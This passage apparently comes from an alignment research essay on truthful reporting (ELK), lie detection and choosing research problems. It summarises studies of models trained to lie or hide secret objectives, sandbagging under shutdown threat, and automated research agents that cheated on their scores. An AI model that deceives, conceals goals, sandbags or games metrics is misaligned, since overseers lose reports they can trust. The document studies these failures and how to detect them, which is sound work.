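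Averaged over the five settings, this kind of training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that described an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Extra training on code or ordinary web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement wasn't just the result of the models forgetting how to lie.

Results varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. The best combination of methods reached about 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint. On the password-locked model, it recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocks. The auditing game was the hardest setting, with 36% honest answers after honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. The design also lowered the starting average, because Wang and colleagues built the harm-pressure set only from questions that Claude answered wrongly under pressure, so the initial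 honesty rate on that set was zero.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies, and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing at random scores 0.5. Asking a model whether its own transcript contained falsehoods scored 0.82 on average, and asking after honesty training and with the honest-only prompt scored 0.88. Steering the model's activations towards honesty scored only 0.54. Probes did so badly in two settings that they stopped pursuing them.

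The models often recognised lies that their developers had specifically trained them to tell. This suggests that teaching a model to lie about one subject doesn't teach it to keep up the lie in every context. But Wang and colleagues say they did not try hard to train models to lie coherently, and a model that lies more coherently might not reveal its lies so easily.

The test with encrypted instructions comes closest to asking a question that people can't check. Training on confessions about unrelated subjects led the model to reveal a message that an overseer without the key couldn't read, which is evidence that honesty can extend beyond the labelled cases. However, the message was an ordinary English sentence, so the model only had to decode it, not find words for an unfamiliar concept. Claude was also fairly honest before its developers trained it to deny the instructions, so the training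 on confessions may have restored that honesty, which is probably easier than creating it.

### Training models to confess

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tests whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit to a secret objective. The researchers wrote 385 high-school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 short conversations.

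The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, which they told it to keep confidential. For example, an AI tutor had to get a suspicious link to its student, and a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. After the training, the answers identified the models with hidden objectives with an average F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions reveal with the share of admissions that are correct. False confessions occurred in at most 1% of cases. The answers also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the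 four tasks.

Interrogations worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones, because the model tended to stand by its first admission. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about a hidden objective, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

These results have two limits. The model reported what its instructions said, whether or not it had carried them out. It also completed the hidden objectives about as often as before training, so the training made it disclose them more but didn't improve its behavior.

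Li and colleagues meet the third condition well, since all the labels came from simple factual questions. But the hidden objective was written in the prompt, and the model only had to repeat it. A goal that a system acquires during training may not exist as a sentence anywhere. The auditing game comes closer to testing that kind of goal, and honesty training was much less successful there, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

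OpenAI tried a related approach in late 2025. It trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its main answer, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. Separating the two rewards removes one reason to hide misconduct, because admitting it doesn't lower the score for the answer. But a judge still has to decide whether the confession is honest, and a judge that can't detect that a diamond is missing will reward a report that everything is fine.

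Both methods train on behaviour, so the proof by Friedl and colleagues rules out a guarantee that they will work. But such training very often works when the hidden objective is written in a prompt.

### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore built 13 models from two versions of Qwen. Each model has a hidden behaviour that it discusses in its reasoning but denies in its answers.

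One model, for example, treats the user as a woman. When the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asks directly what their gender is, it denies knowing.

The researchers checked whether the belief also affected tasks unlike those in training. The secret belief about gender affected 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. Models with secret instructions to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. Such effects are better evidence of knowledge than a single neutral answer, because the belief changes what the model does.

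Cooney and colleagues compared detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies they flag and the share of honest answers they don't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives median results for the original Qwen models when prompted to lie and for the models trained to lie.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
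| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors generally detected prompted lies better in more capable models. This trend is not very reassuring, because two of the three detectors performed close to chance on trained lies.

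The lie detectors seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models with the same secret about gender that other models had learned in training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these prompted models too, so they apparently can't handle this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training weakened the signal this probe uses.

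The threshold is also part of the problem. The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often ranked lies above honest answers, but the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations and it didn't carry over. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration discrepancy in the code behind an influential earlier result for the same method. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, but the corrected figure for lies caught is 73%.

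A fourth detector, another model that read the chain of thought along with the answer, did better, scoring 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had removed cases in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the test favours a detector that reads the reasoning. They also didn't tell the models to hide anything in their reasoning, and future models may be better at controlling what they write there.

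A score of 0.82 would be too low for many uses. Suppose a detector catches 82% of lies and passes 82% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 82 of the 100 lies and 1,782 of the 9,900 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in 20 is correct. The flags could still help an investigator decide where to look first, which Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope for lie detection. Their strong hope is to say with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They conclude that current methods are far from this.

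### Why trained detectors don't transfer

A natural remedy is to train detectors on a wider range of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried this with about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families and 12 settings. In some settings, models changed their stated views to agree with a user, or chose bad chess moves after receiving a prompt with a threat to shut them down for playing too well.

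In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to answer "Did you lie?" on half the types of lie, then tested on the other half. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Longer training and more varied data didn't close the gap.

The transfer that did occur seemed to depend on surface similarity between settings. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability also detected deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general sign of dishonesty.

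Another question in these experiments is whether a model has access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, the prompt begins with examples in which a star marks the correct option, then asks a new question with the star beside a wrong option. Models often choose the starred option and defend it with an argument that doesn't mention the star. The part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about why another part made the choice. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and training on its self-reports wouldn't help. For ELK, this means that a reporter needs access to the part of the predictor that contains the information it is supposed to translate.

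The labels are another weakness. A GPT-5 judge with access to the correct answers changed about a quarter of the original labels, so even a detector that matched the final labels perfectly might be matching the judge's opinion on many unclear cases.

Large models without any special training got the best results. With simple prompts, Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. Models of all sizes also did better when asked whether an AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had.

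This may be less helpful for ELK than it sounds. A capable reader can often see the pressure in the prompt and already knows the correct answer, so it can spot the lie without learning anything about the other model's internal state. In the SmartVault, such a reader could do no more than a better-informed person watching the footage, so a good enough thief could still fool it.

### Using a detector in training

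Developers could also use a lie detector to train a model, by giving a lower reward to answers that the detector flags. The danger is that the model learns to tell lies the detector misses. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that such training reduces deception under three conditions:

- The detector catches a high share of lies.
- The model learns from stored examples instead of answers that it generates during the training (an "off-policy" method).
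- A strong penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The second and third conditions plausibly help because they limit how far the model can search for lies that the detector misses. The first condition is hard to meet on questions that people can't check, where it matters most. Someone has to know which answers are lies to measure the share that the detector catches, and the results on trained lies show how far that share can fall in a new setting. A developer could meet all three conditions on questions that people can check without knowing whether the first holds on the others.

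### Reading what a model is ready to say

Anthropic researchers have tried to read a model's activations without first training a probe on examples of lies. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is a tool for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the average causal effect of each activation on the model's later output, across many contexts.

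Suppose strengthening a certain pattern of activations makes the word "theft" more likely in hundreds of texts. The lens would then associate that pattern with theft. If the pattern appeared while the model was answering a question about the vault, researchers could see it even if the answer never mentioned a theft.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of concepts found this way the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory from neuroscience, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe their plan for a shopping trip but is unaware of the adjustments that keep them upright.

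Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies in a band of the model's middle layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is more a close reading than an independent replication.

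The J-lens could be useful when a model represents an ordinary human concept but leaves it out of its output. If the lens shows that the SmartVault's predictor is disposed to output "tampering" while the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, people would have a reason to investigate, even without a label for that case. This is an advantage over probes trained on examples of known lies.

The lens would help less with the harder parts of ELK. A predictor might represent the theft in terms that match no human word, or in the automatic processing outside the J-space, and then the lens wouldn't show it. Finding a concept also doesn't reveal its role. A human simulator works out what people will believe about the diamond, so "diamond" and "safe" could both be active in its J-space even when the pedestal is empty. To tell it apart from a direct translator, researchers would have to know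 whether those words describe the vault or somebody's belief about it.

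## Choosing the problem and deciding when to switch

A researcher can compare problems by multiplying their estimated chance of solving each one by the estimated value of a solution. Suppose the researcher is choosing between a hard problem $H$, such as alignment, and an implied target $T$, such as truthful reporting. The figures here are invented. Each chance is how much three years of this researcher's work would add to the chance of a solution, not the chance that the whole field succeeds.

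| Problem | Chance added | Value of a solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| $T$ | 10% | 30 | 3 |

The implied target leads 3 to 2, but it would fall behind if its real chance of success were 5%, which would lower its score to 1.5, or if a solution were worth less than 20. Few people can estimate either number to within a factor of two, so this lead is close to a tie.

### Help from one problem to the other

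The table treats the problems as unrelated, but solving $T$ may make $H$ easier. Suppose somebody will attempt $H$ later, with a 2% chance of success if $T$ is still unsolved and 12% if it isn't. A solution to $H$ would include truthful reporting, so once people have $T$, solving $H$ adds only $100 - 30 = 70$. The extra term for $T$ is

$$0.10 \times (0.12 - 0.02) \times 70 = 0.7$$

This raises its score from 3 to 3.7. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the later attempt might have solved both problems anyway.)

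The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research implicitly targets an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Once built, the system would supply a large amount of fast labour for the rest of the alignment problem. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. He also thinks it is much easier, though he accepts that people can dispute this second claim.

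Work on $H$ can also solve $T$. If an unsuccessful attempt at $H$ has a 5% chance of producing a method for truthful reporting, that adds about $0.05 \times 30 = 1.5$ and brings the score of $H$ to 3.5, almost as high as that of $T$. Leaving by-products like this out of the score tends to favour narrow problems, which usually have fewer of them.

A failed attempt can also be useful if it shows the researcher early enough that they should do something else. Suppose a new approach to ontology identification has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, three years of work would have a 30% chance of succeeding, and a solution would be worth 30. If it is unsound, the work will never succeed. Committing to it immediately scores $0.2 \times 0.3 \times 30 = 1.8$, which is worse than either $H$ or $T$ in the table.

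Now suppose two months of attacking the approach on paper would reveal whether it is sound. If it survives, the researcher continues, for a score of 9. If it doesn't, they work on $T$, for a score of 3. On average this gives

$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.2$$

or about 4.0 after allowing for the lost two months. The option with the lowest score is now the best place to start.

This works only if the test separates sound approaches from flawed ones. If half of the flawed approaches also survive the test, a surviving approach has only a one-in-three chance of being sound, and continuing scores 3. The researcher could have scored 3 by working on $T$ from the start, so the two months were wasted.

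### Which part to do first

If a plan needs several parts to succeed, the order doesn't affect its chance of success, but it does affect how much work goes to waste when a part fails. Suppose part A costs $c_A$ and succeeds with probability $p_A$, part B costs $c_B$ and succeeds with probability $p_B$, and the researcher stops at the first failure. Starting with A has an expected cost of $c_A + p_A c_B$, because the researcher reaches B only if A succeeds. Starting with B costs $c_B + p_B c_A$. So A should come first if

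$$c_A + p_A c_B < c_B + p_B c_A$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{1 - p_A}{c_A} > \frac{1 - p_B}{c_B}$$

The researcher should start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of effort. The researcher can order longer plans by the same rule, because swapping two neighbouring parts changes only the expected effort spent on those two.

Suppose a problem has two parts that need ten months each, with success chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and the second part is attempted only if the first succeeds. Doing the hard part first takes $10 + 0.2 \times 10 = 12$ months on average, compared with $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$ months for doing the easy part first. The chance that both succeed is 18% in either order.

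Johannes Mayer, who writes about alignment research, similarly advises working on the hardest part first. Suppose an agenda needs solutions to A, B and C, and nobody knows how to approach C. Work on A will be wasted if C turns out to be impossible, but A is still tempting, especially if it gives quick results that feel like progress. Mayer makes an exception for work on A that would help with C or show whether C can be solved.

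A reader commenting on his advice objected that the hardest part may be unnecessary. The reader imagined a company that matches parents with childcare and wants its calendar to be always available and up to date. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee both when network connections fail. The company would do better to check its carers' licences and accept an occasional double booking. Before attacking the hardest part, this reader would ask whether the whole problem is solvable in principle and whether most of the value is available without that part.

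Mayer replied that a company can make some money with some of its problems unsolved, whereas a 90% solution to alignment would still leave an AI system that kills everyone. So they disagree mainly about what partial success is worth, which depends on the version of truthful reporting being pursued. A worst-case guarantee fails if any part of it fails, so the hardest part should usually come first. A reporter that is honest in most practical cases could still help people catch mistakes, so it is more reasonable to begin with the easier cases.

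Another reader pointed out that working on easier versions of a hard problem builds tools and intuition that help solve it. This is compatible with the formula, which treats the time each part takes and its chance of success as fixed. If six months on an easy version would double the chance of solving the hard one, the researcher should account for that benefit before deciding what order to work in.

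The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt treats research as a series of decisions under uncertainty. In his account, the best order also depends on when failures become visible. One of his examples has a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. If the researcher learns the result of each task only at the end, the short task has a failure chance of 0.20 per hour, compared with 0.15 for the long one, so it should come first. If a failure could become obvious at any moment, the right measure is the failure rate

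$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{c}$$

which is 0.21 per hour for the short task and 0.23 for the long one. The long task should then come first.

Steinhardt also recommends looking for evidence that is easy to get about every part before finishing any of them. For example, a team can fake one component to test the others. To test the rest of the SmartVault plan without a working reporter, developers could stage thefts, write the correct answers by hand, and see whether a planner trained on those answers protects the diamond. But if the reporter is the main source of doubt, they should fake everything else and test the reporter.

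The ordering rule changes if any one part would be enough. The researcher can then stop at the first success, so the part with the highest chance of success per month of work should come first. If two methods for the same job each take ten months and have success chances of 0.9 and 0.2, starting with the likelier one takes 11 months on average, and starting with the other takes 18. Someone comparing several ways to train a reporter usually needs only one of them to work.

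### Difficulties that nobody can state yet

Advice about the hardest part of a problem assumes that someone can identify it. Christiano recommends working on the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely, even if solving them wouldn't solve the whole problem and more are likely to appear. He tries not to become too pessimistic about a research direction until he can see fairly clearly where it gets stuck.

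His critics think this could divert effort from the most important work, because stating the difficulty may be the hard part. They would look for similar failures across many proposals and try to formalise what those failures have in common. In the meantime, they would mostly ignore proposals that don't obviously address the suspected bottleneck. They also worry that working from concrete failure stories misses dangers nobody has thought of.

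Christiano answers that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal. Researchers can give examples, explain why particular methods fail on them, and say where in a plan the trouble would appear. He agrees that several failures may have a common cause, but thinks that studying one of them closely is a good way to find that cause. He also says he doesn't know of any alignment method that overcomes all the concrete difficulties but fails for the vaguer reasons his critics have in mind.

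Christiano compares the dispute to one about secure communication. A cryptographer sees that attackers can intercept messages and works on a better way to distribute keys. A sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano thinks the cryptographer is making progress, even though many other security problems remain. He concedes that his approach would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no way to describe concretely how, though he hasn't seen such an argument.

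Christiano's approach seems better for most researchers because it lets them find out when they are wrong. But the critics' warning is a good reason to reserve some time for turning vague worries into examples. ELK shows that this can work, since it turned the worry that a system might tell us what we want to hear into a specific example, the human simulator. If a researcher can't turn a worry into an example after a month, the worry may still be right, but that researcher probably isn't ready to work on it.

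*Legibility* can also mean that a problem is easy for decision-makers to understand. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to let an AI system be deployed while a problem they understand looks unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment, even though problems they don't understand may remain. The essay concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

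Lies that users can catch are highly legible, much more so than a human simulator. Training models not to tell detectable lies could therefore remove the most visible reason for caution and leave the human simulator in place. How much this matters depends on whether leaders would delay deployment over a visible problem. If they would deploy the system anyway, fixing the problem simply improves it. Experiments that expose human simulators seem worthwhile either way, because they make a hidden failure visible before anyone claims to have fixed it.

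### When AI agents do the research

AI agents can now do some alignment research, which changes both the cost of a project and what a person adds to it. Much depends on whether anyone can tell good results from bad ones. Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people evaluate it:

- **Research with a numerical score**, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks, is the easiest to evaluate.
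- **Ordinary empirical research** requires more judgement, but experiments and predictions can expose mistakes.
- **Conceptual research**, such as developing alignment methods that nobody can test yet, leaves people to think and argue, often without reaching agreement.

He is cautiously optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and more worried about conceptual research, but he thinks automated experiments could help with conceptual work by testing better ways to evaluate it.

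In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem that OpenAI researchers had studied in 2023. The result is scored 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the paper's researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

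The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. When they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and used the resulting score to work out the correct label.

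*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and excessive agreement with users. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model.

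A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares as the score. This rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero.

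For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

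The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

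We can learn little about ELK from these results, though Chen and colleagues give it as an example of a hard-to-supervise task. As with MASK, a human simulator could do well on their deception benchmarks, so agents might raise the score through hundreds of small experiments without getting closer to a direct translator.

The agents do change the calculation for problems that have a good metric. Suppose a researcher could add 40 percentage points to the chance of solving a measurable problem worth 10, for a score of 4, which is higher than $T$'s original 3. If there is a 90% chance that agents would solve the problem anyway, the researcher's work matters only in the other 10% of cases, and the score falls to 0.4. The agents have made the problem more tractable but a worse choice for this researcher.

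Designing evaluations may be a better use of researchers' time, because Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move there from proposing and testing ideas. A researcher interested in truthful reporting could build tests in which a model knows something its overseers can't check, keep some of the tests secret, and let agents search for training methods that pass. The results would be only as good as the tests' ability to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

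Postponing some experiments may also make sense. If a project would take 30 months by hand but only three months with agents that will be available in a year, a researcher who waits would finish in 15 months. They could spend the year on theory or better tests. Waiting is a mistake if people need the result sooner, or if nobody will be able to check what the agents produce.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking automated alignment research could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. If training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

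According to Bowkis and colleagues, human judgement is systematically flawed on some tasks, including dividing resources between research directions. An AI system's advice about which subproblem to choose is therefore hard to check. A researcher can instead ask the system for missing options, counterexamples and arithmetic errors, which are easier to verify than a recommendation.

### Personal fit and the rest of the field

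The best problem for one researcher may be a poor choice for another. Suppose a typical researcher would add 2% to the chance of solving $H$, but a mathematician with a relevant idea would add 4%. The mathematician's score for $H$ is then 4, which is higher than the 3 they would get for $T$ if their chance there were average. A short trial gives better evidence of fit than interest alone. After a month, the researcher can ask whether they have found a counterexample that was new to others in the field, or completed an experiment that changed someone's mind. Still wanting to continue after several ideas have failed is also a good sign.

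The choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. Under logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year on a problem adds an amount proportional to $w/z$, where $z$ is the total effort so far and $w$ is the value of a solution multiplied by the problem's tractability. Suppose $w$ is 3 for $T$ and 2 for $H$. The field does best when another year would add the same amount to either problem:

$$\frac{3}{z_T} = \frac{2}{z_H}$$

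So 60% of the total effort should go to $T$, which has the larger weight, and 40% to $H$. If the field has spent 90 researcher-years on $T$ and 10 on $H$, another researcher-year adds $3/90 \approx 0.03$ on $T$ and $2/10 = 0.2$ on $H$. The next researcher should choose $H$, where a year adds six times as much. This reasoning doesn't apply if nobody has a way to start on $H$.

The evidence is mixed on whether people working on the same problem should deliberately try different approaches. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents given different starting directions improved faster and scored higher than agents that chose their own, which soon concentrated on a few ideas. But Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of their agents' ideas and the results, and giving five agents different human ideas didn't help.

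In both experiments, agents could measure how well an idea worked within hours and change course. Researchers working on worst-case ELK have no such measure and could all make the same mistake for years, which is a better reason to spread out. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific laboratories allocate resources, also provides some evidence for exploring. Using simulations, it estimated that the laboratories would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations if they hadn't explored. But neither measure shows whether exploration helps to solve a particular hard problem.

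### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before starting a project, researchers should decide what would make them stop. After a year of work, they can easily explain away a bad result or believe that one more experiment will bring success, and a rule written in advance makes this harder.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each quarter of work has a 20% chance of success, and if it isn't, it never succeeds. The table shows what the researcher should believe as failures accumulate.

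| Failed quarters | Chance the approach is sound | Chance of success in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |

If the best alternative offers a steady 5% chance per quarter of an equally valuable result, the researcher should switch after five failed quarters. If switching would take several months of preparation, they should continue somewhat longer. They should switch earlier if a better alternative appears, even if nothing has gone wrong with the current approach.

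A good milestone can help a researcher decide sooner whether to switch. Suppose that after two quarters, a sound approach has a 90% chance of passing some test and a flawed one has a 30% chance. If the approach fails, the chance that it is sound drops from 39% to 8%, and the chance of success in the next quarter is less than 2%. The researcher can then stop nine months earlier than they would based on the table alone. If the approach passes, the chance that it is sound rises to 66%, which justifies continuing.

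The agents in the August 2026 study had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and couldn't edit the description afterwards. A person can do something similar by writing a page with their current estimate, the result they expect by a given date, the result that would make them stop, and what they would do instead. Giving the page to a colleague makes it harder to reinterpret later. Christiano expected that ARC might recognise a failure of its programme within 6 to 12 months, which could be the basis for a stopping rule if ARC also specified what failure would look like.

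The rule should also say what to abandon. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may rule out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an approach. He once spent months on different approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had had the necessary evidence within a couple of weeks. A researcher working on truthful reporting might write down these responses:

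| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| An experiment fails because of a bug or a bad setting | Fix it and run the experiment again |
| A counterexample defeats the approach, and every repair recreates the original problem | Try another approach to the same problem |
| Several different approaches fail for the same reason | Spend a fixed period on that reason, then switch problems if nothing changes |
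| AI agents achieve the target score | Test the method on unseen cases, then work on what the score leaves out |
| Using a solution to $T$ turns out to require most of the work on $H$ | Lower the estimated value of $T$ and compare the problems again |

A researcher can return to an abandoned approach later. As in Wu's model, failures elsewhere can make it look better by showing that the whole problem is harder than it seemed. Before switching, the researcher should write down why the approach failed and what would justify returning to it, such as a new way to test reporters or a proof of the one step they couldn't complete.
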